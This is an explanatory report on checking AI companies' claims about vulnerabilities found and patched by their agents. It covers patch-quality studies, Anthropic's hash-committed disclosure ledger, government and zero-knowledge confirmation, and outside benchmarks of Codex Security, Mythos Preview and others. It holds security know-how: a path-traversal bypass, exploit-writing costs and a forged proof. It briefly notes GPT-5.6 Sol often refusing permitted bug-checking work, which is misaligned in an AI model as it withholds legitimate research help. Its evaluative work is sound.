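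The 33% is not the share of patches that left a way to attack, because a safe patch can also fail the developers' new tests. One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function, which lists the values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed PHP because the code treated both limits as text when neither was. A patch that rejects any limit that isn't text would stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But it would also reject `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept, so it would fail the developers' new test and break programs that rely on the old behaviour. A patch might also pass the new tests and still leave a way to attack.

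Le and colleagues also found that an agent's score depends on what information it is given about the test. When they gave it the proof of concept for the Go bugs, the share of patches that stopped the proof of concept rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

In a second experiment, *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for attacks that still worked after patching, using 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent wrote a working attack, a second wrote a patch that blocked it, and the first then tried to break the patched program with a different attack on the same flaw. The first agent succeeded in 41% of runs, and the second then had to improve the patch.

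To score the final patches, the researchers used attacks that neither agent had seen. They compared the results with those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it had a single attempt at each patch:

| Type of unseen attack | Blocked by Claude Code's patches | Blocked by P2Patch's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that still work after the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

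The second row exists because human programmers write incomplete patches too. One of the examples is plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could name a file `../escape.txt` so that the library wrote it outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the path of the folder:

```
folder:               /tmp/x/target
../escape.txt      →  /tmp/x/escape.txt       rejected
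../target_EVIL/f   →  /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f    accepted
```

The last path begins with the right characters but leads to a different folder. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by including the slash after `target` in the comparison. Anyone who counted merged patches in 2016 would have counted the first fix as a success.

*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches in general are defective. About 7% do not fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduce a new one. This rate is not directly comparable with the results of the two experiments, whose tests were more demanding than an ordinary review, but it means that expecting a perfect record from an agent would be unreasonable.

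Other experiments gave worse results for machine-written patches. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) analysed 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities and found that 51% used a fundamentally wrong approach. On average, the patches scored 0.83 for preserving what the program did but only 0.25 for fixing the flaw. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a test in which the best of twelve models fixed five of 23 Python vulnerabilities (21.7%, with an interval of 10% to 42%).

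These rates don't apply directly to the 72 or the 629, because the experiments tested patches that no maintainer had reviewed. Review should remove many of the bad patches. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), experts can usually tell whether a patch addresses the underlying defect, but checking is too slow for today's backlogs.

Anthropic sent a proposed patch with each radare2 report, but pancake writes that the patches often needed reworking. Some fixed the symptom instead of the cause, some missed design decisions that affected the repair, and some left similar bugs in nearby code. Following up on a single report could uncover four more bugs. The 372 reports eventually grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

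Pancake doesn't say how many of the patches needed changes. But Anthropic's count rises by one whether a maintainer merges Claude's patch as written or rewrites it first. The 629 therefore measures how many reported flaws have been fixed, and gives almost no information about how well Claude writes patches.

### How to check a count

A reader who wants to check a count should first ask the developer for a list of the commits that separates repairs from hardening and links each repair to a description of the flaw. Without this list, the reader can still judge the count by its definition but can't test it.

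The next step is to draw a random sample, since the developer's own examples will probably be its best. The sample needn't be large. If someone checked 30 of CodeMender's 72 fixes, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong, there would very probably be no more than five bad ones in the whole set. If six were bad, a sample of that size would miss them all only about 3% of the time.

For each commit in the sample, the discussion on the project's website or mailing list may show whether the maintainer considered the problem a vulnerability and how much of the patch changed during review, but it may not show who wrote the first version. In Patch the Planet, for example, Trail of Bits' engineers develop and submit patches with the help of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, by June 2026 they had identified hundreds of issues in 19 projects and merged dozens of patches. To show what the agent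 contributed, an AI developer would have to publish the agent's original patch next to the merged one.

The next step is to test the patch itself. The original proof of concept and several variants of it should work on the old version and fail on the new one. For plexus-utils, a tester would try longer paths, absolute paths and folders with similar names. Iranmanesh and colleagues record each attempt as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. The inconclusive category is important because a broken test setup can also make an attack fail, which is easy to mistake for a successful patch.

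Finally, the project's later history may show that the patch did not last. If the commit's identifier begins with `abc1234` and it changed `extensions.c`, these commands find most of the evidence:

```
git tag --contains abc1234               # releases that include the patch
git log abc1234..HEAD --grep=abc1234     # later commits that mention it
git log abc1234..HEAD -- extensions.c    # later changes to the same file
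```

The second command finds most reverts, because Git normally puts the identifier of the original commit in the message. The third may find a follow-up fix that doesn't mention the first fix. Both work better on older patches, because a patch from last month has had little time to fail, and the one in plexus-utils lasted nine years.

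## Claims about flaws that are still secret

Anyone can test a merged patch, because both the flaw and the repair are public, but most of the flaws behind the largest figures are still secret. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed to have found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would be irresponsible, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

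Even a small hint can help an attacker. One of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues could describe was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines over a network. They ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD's code about a thousand times, asking it to focus on a different file each time, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew which run would succeed. An attacker who learned the name of the file could skip the runs on other files.

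Outsiders therefore had to take the totals on trust. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but his denial is just as hard to check without the details.

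### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic's ledger lets outsiders check some of the company's claims later. It relies on a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single character of the document produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the document.

For the NSS flaw, the process has four steps. Anthropic first puts its report into a fixed format, which looks roughly like this:

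```
{"bug_class":"oob-write","description":"...","project":"nss","title":"..."}
```

The fields are in alphabetical order with no spaces between them, because one extra space would change the hash. According to Anthropic, the real document also contains the flaw's location, steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a fingerprint of the proof of concept.

Anthropic then computes the document's SHA-3-512 hash, which is 128 characters long, and publishes only that. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the document itself. Finally, a reader downloads the document and recomputes the hash, for example with this command:

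```
openssl dgst -sha3-512 report.json
```

If the result matches the hash in the ledger, this is the document that Anthropic committed to.

The method would fail if Anthropic could write two reports with the same hash and decide later which one to reveal. Finding such a pair takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts for a good *n*-bit hash. That is about 2¹¹² attempts for the 224-bit hashes Carlini and colleagues used in April and about 2²⁵⁶ for the ledger's 512-bit hashes, both far more than any computer could make. The report also has to be hard to guess, since an attacker could hash many guesses and look for a match, but nobody is likely to guess a long technical report word for word.

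### What a match proves

A match between the document and its hash proves that this exact text existed by the time the hash became public. Besides helping to show who was first, this means Anthropic can't quietly lower a severity rating after a maintainer has disagreed with it, because the document includes Claude's original rating.

Until Anthropic reveals a report, its hash is evidence only that some document exists. Carlini and colleagues note that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A match between a revealed report and its hash does not prove that the flaw is real, new or serious, but outsiders can test the flaw once they have the report.

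A developer could also mislead readers by choosing what to reveal. Suppose it commits to 1,000 guesses, 50 turn out to be right, and it reveals only those. Every revealed hash would match, and the agent would seem never to make a mistake. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes from the ledger makes this harder, because the other 950 would remain visible. However, if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the commitment date, so they can't tell what was wrong with the entry.

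The revealed flaws are also unlikely to be typical. Anthropic can publish a flaw sooner if the maintainer fixes it quickly, and maintainers patch serious flaws far more often than minor ones.

Most candidates have no hash. In April, Carlini and colleagues claimed to have found thousands of flaws but published hashes of 15 documents. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, which left at least 30,617 of the 37,966 candidates, about four in five, without one.

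The ledger's dates also don't reliably show when a hash became public. In May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger could be used to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". In an early version of its *Disclosure ledger*, Anthropic promised to publish each hash "immediately" after an outside firm had validated the finding. But it did not update the ledger between its launch on 22 May and late August, so a hash dated June may not have been public until nearly three months later. Anthropic now says that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

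Outsiders can therefore prove only the date of the earliest copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved. This matters when two teams claim the same flaw. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. If a hash first appears after another team has published the flaw, it can't show that Anthropic found the flaw independently.

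### Checking the ledger against the dashboard

Outsiders can also check whether Anthropic's figures agree with each other. In a comparison for VulnCheck at the start of September 2026, Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The main ledger had 82 CVE and 77 GHSA identifiers, while the separate lists had 70 and 49. Garrity suspected that AI had helped to produce the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough.

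Most of the gaps have since grown:

| | Start of September | Start of November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| CVEs and GHSAs issued | 462 | 733 |
| CVEs and GHSAs on the public lists | 119 | 158 |

Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch, which could have explained most of the gap between patched and fixed flaws in September. At about three patches a day, roughly 150 of the 421 patches would have been less than 45 days old.

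The delay can't explain most of the gap in November. By then, all 421 of the earlier patches were about two months old, but the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed, so at least 204 patched flaws had passed the usual waiting period without being listed as fixed. Anthropic may have extended the period for some of them, and it may be slow to update the ledger. It gives no reason on the dashboard or in the accompanying notes.

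Some identifiers are missing because Anthropic lists each one only after the disclosure window has closed and the organisation that assigned it has published the record. Even so, the share of identifiers that readers could look up fell from 26% in September to 22% in November.

Garrity's doubts about Anthropic's true positive rate, then 91.4%, also came from the ledger, where withdrawn entries outnumbered fixed ones. But the 245 withdrawn entries were only 9% of the total, so 91% of the ledger would have been valid even if all of them had been false positives.

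Those 245 mistakes would be in addition to the ones the outside firms had already rejected, though. If the firms wrongly confirmed 9% of the flaws they passed, the true rate would be 91% of 91.4%, or about 83%. This is close to the worst case, unless withdrawals were more common among the reviewed findings than among the rest. Some of the withdrawn entries may not have been mistakes, since Anthropic also withdraws known issues and edited reports. The withdrawals don't contradict Anthropic's rate, but they are a good reason to ask the company for a breakdown by cause.

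The number of entries that need such a breakdown has probably grown. If each of the 5,087 reported flaws has one entry, the ledger contains 2,262 other entries. Anthropic has not yet reported some of these, and has withdrawn the rest or marked them as duplicates.

Some early omissions have since been corrected. In June, Garrity noted that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw and the only CVE that Anthropic had named in April for a new flaw. It is now on the CVE list.

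### Deadlines for publication

Anthropic's disclosure policy is a partial answer to Schneier, because it limits how long outsiders have to rely on trust. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives these periods:

| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
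| Usual wait for full details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic can extend a deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and can adjust it further in exceptional cases. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days.

Garrity pointed out in June that the policy seemed to contradict itself. Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first, but it also planned to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic most likely meant to publish a short description first and the full report later. The new version keeps both rules with shorter periods, so the policy is still unclear.

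The shorter wait after a patch should make claims easier to check without helping attackers much, because the patch already shows them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the CVE numbers of old Linux flaws and the commits that fixed them, and it used these to write working attacks. One attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The deadlines for unpatched flaws are much harder to keep. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, so the 90 days for the last of them ended on 20 August. By November maintainers had patched 629 flaws in total. Even if all 629 were among the 1,596, another 967 were overdue for publication without a known patch, apart from any that Anthropic had withdrawn or found to be duplicates. Publishing them all would let outsiders check a large part of Anthropic's claims but also give attackers hundreds of unpatched flaws. Keeping them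 secret would protect users for longer but weaken the policy as an answer to Schneier.

Early signs of this problem had appeared by June. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, according to Garrity, and another 168 were due within a month.

The policy also sets no deadline for the 87% of candidates that Anthropic hadn't reported by 2 November, because the time limit starts when the maintainer receives the report.

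### Letting other people see the evidence

A developer can also show a secret flaw to somebody whom readers trust, or prove mathematically that it exists. These methods answer different questions:

| Method | Is the flaw real? | Is it new? | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Testable after the reveal | Partly testable after the reveal | Nothing beyond the public evidence, after the reveal |
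| Paid reviewers | Yes, in their judgement | Often unknown | The reviewers, and the developer's choice of what they see |
| Government agency | Yes, in its judgement | Yes, as far as it knows | The agency |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows that an input triggers it | No | The software that checks the proof |

Of the last three, developers have used paid review the most. By April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports, and by November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates.

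The firms agree with Claude much more often than maintainers do. On 2 November, Anthropic compared Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 flaws in the ledger, and 88% were identical. Claude had rated 1,430 of the flaws high or critical, and the firms also rated 1,373 of these (96%) high or critical. In Garrity's September data, maintainers accepted only about half of Claude's serious ratings.

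The two comparisons cover different flaws, so this doesn't show that the firms are too generous. Anthropic prioritizes reporting flaws that reviewers consider serious, so the ledger should contain few flaws whose ratings the firms had lowered. In May, when the comparison covered all the confirmed flaws, reviewers agreed with 69% of the serious ratings. To find out whether the firms are too generous, someone would have to compare their ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws.

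The ledger allows a better kind of review. An outsider could pick 60 entries at random and ask Anthropic to show those reports to an independent reviewer in confidence. The reviewer would recompute each report's hash and compare it with the ledger, so Anthropic couldn't substitute stronger reports. If all 60 flaws were real, false reports would very probably make up less than 5% of the ledger.

Anthropic's partners could also provide evidence about the flaws in their own software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its rules in May to let Glasswing partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. If partners choose to share them, outsiders could check some of the 10,000 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic and its partners claimed.

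### Confirmation by a government

The clearest example of government confirmation involves flaws in mathematics rather than mistakes in code. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

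Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had vouched for a discovery that AI companies had reported to the US government. He told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the affected algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency.

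This covers validity and novelty, which a hash can't show. But the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't report whether the British agency had repeated the work. The two governments' statements may therefore rest on a single check. Agencies are also unlikely to vouch for each of thousands of ordinary software flaws.

Secrecy also encourages rumours. After online speculation about AI breakthroughs, cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group in November to assess claimed advances in breaking encryption. No public evidence had confirmed a practical break when *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) described the group. Such a group could be a useful alternative to government review if developers let its members see the evidence.

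Developers don't need to keep every weakness secret. Anthropic used Claude to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The company asked academics to confirm its results and told HAWK's designers in June 2026. It later published the attack in full, so any cryptographer could check it.

### Proving a flaw without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In the classic form, a checker repeatedly sets the prover a random challenge. If a bluffing prover has a 50% chance of passing each challenge, the chance of passing 20 in a row is about one in a million. In practice, software carries out the exchange.

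For a software flaw, the statement could look like this:

```
public:   the source code of NSS
secret:   an input
claim:    running the code on this input writes outside the list
```

A valid proof would show that a triggering input exists, without revealing that the input needs 23 extensions. Unlike a hash, the proof would be evidence of a real defect before the patch. It wouldn't show that the flaw was new, or that an attacker could reach it in ordinary use. This version would also tell attackers which program to search. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the program, so it is difficult to do for large software.

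None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google counts discussed so far comes with a proof of this kind. But Google used one in March 2026 for a different security claim, that future quantum computers could break a common type of encryption more easily than experts had thought. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says the aim was to let others verify the result without showing attackers how to achieve it. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that Google claimed its method needed 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Experts had expected at least 20 times as many.

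The proof system itself had vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm exploited memory and logic errors in Google's code to forge a proof of a better result than Google's. Bischoff explains that the forged proof was for an impossible method, one that used none of a basic type of quantum operation. Google repaired the code, and its scientific claim was unaffected. But the secret did not last long, and Bischoff considers the attempt a failure.

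In March, OpenAI made some of the flaws it reported checkable more simply, by listing their CVEs. Its joint statement with Anthropic on cryptography contains neither a zero-knowledge proof nor a hash. If each company had published a hash of its findings with the statement, outsiders could later have confirmed what each knew by 5 December. The hashes would not have revealed the methods or the exact discovery dates.

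## Outside tests: what exists, why there are few, how to run one

Outsiders who can't see a developer's secret findings can still run its agent on other code and count what it finds. Several groups have done this since the summer of 2026. Governments started testing earlier, but their published tests measure a different skill.

### Government tests and Epoch AI's review

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

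The other kind of test was an attack on a simulated network. The main attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

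These results are weak evidence about recall in source code. An attacker needs only one way in, so a model could take over the whole network after missing most of its weaknesses. AISI plans to track how well AI systems find vulnerabilities in real software, which would be closer to what a buyer needs.

In June 2026 OpenAI said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was working with it to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release. The announcement doesn't describe the tests or give results, so readers can't use the tests as evidence of how well the models perform.

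Epoch AI combined about fifteen existing benchmarks into one index, without running any tests of its own. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting them. Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because spending on the search had risen at the same time and the public benchmarks for finding flaws in source code had become too easy.

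Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical gains in finding flaws were probably better judgement of severity and fewer false alarms. The gain in judging severity now looks doubtful, since by September maintainers had accepted only about half of the serious ratings Claude gave to flaws. But Mythos Preview could still have judged severity better than earlier models did.

Some of Epoch AI's evidence came from companies in Project Glasswing. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of vulnerability. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. Palo Alto Networks added that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

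These companies know their own code well, so they are good judges of whether a finding matters. But Epoch AI's summary mentions no partner that gave an older model the same budget and staff for comparison. Anthropic also supplied the access and the credits, and partners have little reason to announce disappointing results. Mozilla's report is the most useful because it includes a count. According to the LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the 271 flaws Mythos found were among 423 security bugs that Firefox's developers fixed in April 2026.

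### Two tests of Codex Security

The closest thing to an outside check of OpenAI's 92% is a University of Illinois study, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It tested agents on 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a vulnerability into one of nine projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and curl. Each agent got the change, its commit message and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw and no project history, where it could have looked up the fix. An agent got credit only if its report explained the cause of the vulnerability.

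Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice, once in OpenAI's general coding tool and once in Codex Security. They did the same with Claude Opus 5.5 and the Defending Code harness, which Anthropic publishes as an example for security teams.

| | Flaws tested | Recall | Findings per change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general tool | 265 | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 (mean) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Security | 265 | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 (mean) |
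| Claude Opus 5.5, general tool | 260 | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 (median) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Defending Code | 260 | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 (median) |

Codex Security found 126 of the 265 flaws, a recall of 48% (interval 42% to 54%). That is about half the 92% that OpenAI reported for Aardvark, even though Aardvark used an older model. The strict scoring explains part of the gap. For about 54 of the 139 flaws it missed, Codex Security reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong cause. Counting those would raise its recall to 68%.

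OpenAI's harness, Codex Security, lowered recall mainly because it more often reported nothing. Of the 31 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found only when run in the general tool, Codex Security reported nothing on 21. Reporting less could be worthwhile if it also meant fewer false alarms, but the study couldn't measure this because nobody checked whether reports of anything other than the known flaw were right.

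The test also left out some of Codex Security's capabilities. Yang and colleagues turned off delegation to multiple agents, and the scan's rules forbade long builds and tests. An agent that normally confirms its findings by running the program would have had little chance to do so.

The second test comes from Snyk, a company that sells a code scanner. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 108 flaws in 20 web applications. Some of the flaws were already in demonstration programs, and the researchers planted the rest with the help of AI models. For most flaws, a report counted only if it located both the line where the attacker's data enters and the line where it does damage, to within two lines.

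| Tool | Flaws matched |
|---|---|
| Snyk Code, a conventional scanner | 89 of 108 |
| Claude Code's security review, with Opus 5 | 85 of 108 |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 of 108 |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 108 |

Codex Security's score depends heavily on the two-line rule. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one scan matched 34 flaws (31% recall) under that rule, but would have matched 80 (74%) if naming the right files had been enough. It often pointed to the start of a function when the dangerous line was further down.

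All the authors work for Snyk, and one of them runs Snyk Code. They disclose this, publish their data, and rescored everything under 20 other rules. Snyk Code still came first under 18 of the 20, though how badly Codex Security scored depended heavily on the rule. The AI tools also found at least seven real flaws missing from both the authors' list and Snyk Code's results, and Codex Security reported all seven.

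Both groups tested the version of Codex Security that runs on a user's own copy of the code, not the cloud service behind OpenAI's largest figures. No one outside OpenAI has yet checked the 792 critical findings or the half a million fixes.

### Tests by other competitors

Other vendors have published less detailed comparisons. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* covers flaws that let a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos, running inside Anthropic's Claude Security, came 15th of 17 in recall. According to Plushcap's summary of the test, Mythos found 20 of 144 confirmed flaws (13.9%, interval 9% to 21%), and 80% of its reports were correct.

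Semgrep acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. Claude Security searched for many kinds of flaw, not just this one. Its reports were scored by a language model, while the other models' reports were scored with a fixed matching rule.

Researchers at Checkmarx Zero, part of another security vendor, scanned a production codebase with Claude Code Security. VentureBeat reports that only two of its eight findings were real. With so few findings, the true precision could be anywhere from 7% to 59%.

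Fluid Attacks tested general coding agents on 100 real flaws and 100 harmless decoys. Codex and Claude Code raised almost no false alarms but missed more than nine in ten of the real flaws, while the company's own scanner caught 72% of them when run with one model. Endor Labs reported that its scanner found 192 real vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as any other tool in its test.

In the comparisons by Snyk, Fluid Attacks and Endor Labs, the tester's own product found the most flaws. This could happen even if every test was honest, because vendors whose products lose may not publish their results.

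| Who ran the test | What they tested | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos Preview's skill at attacking systems | A government body with no product to sell |
| Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview on their own code | Anthropic gave them access and credits |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex Security and Defending Code on 265 real flaws | University researchers |
| Tal and colleagues | Codex Security and Claude Code on 108 flaws in web applications | They work for Snyk, whose scanner came first |
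| Semgrep | Claude Security on 144 access-control flaws | It sells a competing product |
| Checkmarx Zero | Claude Code Security on one codebase | Its parent company sells a competing product |

### A test of the model is not a test of the agent

A dispute over Mythos Preview shows how much test results depend on the setup. Shortly after Anthropic announced the model, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model's skill. Fort's employer, AISLE, sells a competing system.

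Fort gave eight models just the function that contained a serious FreeBSD flaw, explained where the function's data came from, and asked whether it was secure. All eight found the flaw, including one model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, even though the prompt told the models to consider what happens when certain numbers wrap around, which is central to that flaw.

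Critics replied that Fort had handed the models the right piece of code, which Mythos Preview had to search for. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, researchers gave other models the whole file instead, and none found the flaw. Even when the researchers narrowed the task to the right function, none found it reliably.

A model that detects a real flaw may also report flaws in sound code. After a reader raised this, Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. At that rate, a model checking a program with 10,000 functions would raise more than 6,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because a repaired function looks more suspicious than an ordinary one. One model was correct all three times, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 56%.

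Fort argued that a good system can do the narrowing down, so the system matters more than the model. Fort never claimed that the small models could find the flaws unaided. AISLE has some evidence for the argument from curl, where its system found six new vulnerabilities after Mythos had scanned the code and the team had fixed what Mythos found, according to Fort's comment on the LessWrong essay. But this is evidence about AISLE's full system, not about small models alone.

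The essay also reports that Bruce Schneier, who called Mythos marketing hype and cited AISLE's research, appears to be an adviser to the company.

Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw, and that Opus 4.6 also found the one in OpenBSD. But according to the LessWrong essay, Semgrep had tested the same two models on both flaws without success. Because the models were the same, the different results probably came from the prompts, the harness and some luck.

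Other studies have measured the effect of the setup more directly:

| Change | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol moved from a general tool to Codex Security | 55.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 moved from a general tool to Defending Code | 73.8% | 81.5% |
| Opus 5 given a general audit prompt instead of Claude Code's security review | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna run at its highest effort instead of its lowest | 5.3% | 17.3% |

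The third row covers only three types of flaw. Claude Code's instructions tell the model to ignore one of them and to report the other two only if it is extremely confident. When Tal and colleagues removed these instructions, the same model found seven more flaws. Someone who tested Opus 5 without the instructions would overestimate what a customer gets.

The last row is from *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test on ordinary bugs. As recall rose, the cost rose from $8 to $131. The paper also reports that coding agents found less than 1% of the bugs when told to audit a whole repository at once. Splitting the files into small groups, each with its own session, raised this share about tenfold.

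A harness can also prevent code from reaching the model. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes a demonstration in which five of six harnesses dropped a file before the model saw it, without notifying the user. The study didn't measure how often this happens in real projects. But in Tal and colleagues' test of a scanner called DeepSec, the file-selection step passed along the code for only 56 of the 108 flaws, so even a perfect model would have missed the other 52.

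### Why there are so few tests

Restricted access was probably the main reason there were few outside tests until the summer. Codex Security became available to paying customers in March 2026, but it worked only on GitHub repositories connected to OpenAI's service. On 28 July, OpenAI released a command-line tool that works on a local copy of the code. Yang and colleagues and Tal and colleagues published their tests in October.

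According to Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI*, anyone can now install the tool, read its code and change it. To run a scan, they need a ChatGPT account or an API key, because the model still runs on OpenAI's servers. Some scans of full repositories may also require Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which OpenAI verifies users' identities. OpenAI offers the cloud service to ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro users.

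OpenAI's documentation says the local version is for code the user is authorized to assess, so testers still need permission or code of their own. Safety filters can also interfere with testing. Paina and colleagues wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol to check reported bugs, but it often refused.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the small number of outside tests. Most researchers couldn't afford to repeat OpenAI's $1.2 million search of Linux, but a useful test can be much smaller. Yang and colleagues' 265 scans with Codex Security cost about $990 at the average price. Tal and colleagues recorded $1,594 in model costs for all their main runs. A university department or a large customer could afford either.

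Getting a reliable list of flaws is the hard part. Yang and colleagues started with more than 7,000 records and ended up with 265 usable cases, 48 of which needed human judgement. Paina and colleagues checked 100 bugs from their own list by hand and rejected 12. This work takes expertise and time, and testers have to repeat it when new models have trained on the old flaws.

Model versions also change during a test. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. According to Epoch AI, a later version completed it in three of ten attempts. Tests are still possible, but their results go out of date quickly. In Yang and colleagues' general tool, GPT-6 Sol found 76% of the flaws, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they had used to test Codex Security.

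Contracts could be another obstacle, since some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. There is little sign of this with Codex Security, because two groups have published unflattering results and their data. Project Glasswing did restrict the sharing of findings, at least until Anthropic relaxed its rules in May.

No law seems to require developers to have an outsider check their agents' recall, either. VentureBeat noted after Codex Security's launch that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had submitted its detection claims to an independent audit. But laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives have compared antivirus programs for about twenty years without a legal requirement, because vendors want a good score to show their customers. Developers of vulnerability-finding agents could support a similar laboratory.

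### How to run a fair test

A tester should first publish a plan covering which tools to run, how much to spend, what counts as finding a flaw, and when the results will come out. This makes it harder to change the scoring after seeing the results, or to drop the test if they are unwelcome.

**Freeze the version and the budget.** This command runs a fixed version of OpenAI's tool and stops when the estimated cost passes $20:

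```
npx @openai/codex-security@0.1.24 scan . \
    --output-dir /results/codex/run-1 --max-cost 20 --json
```

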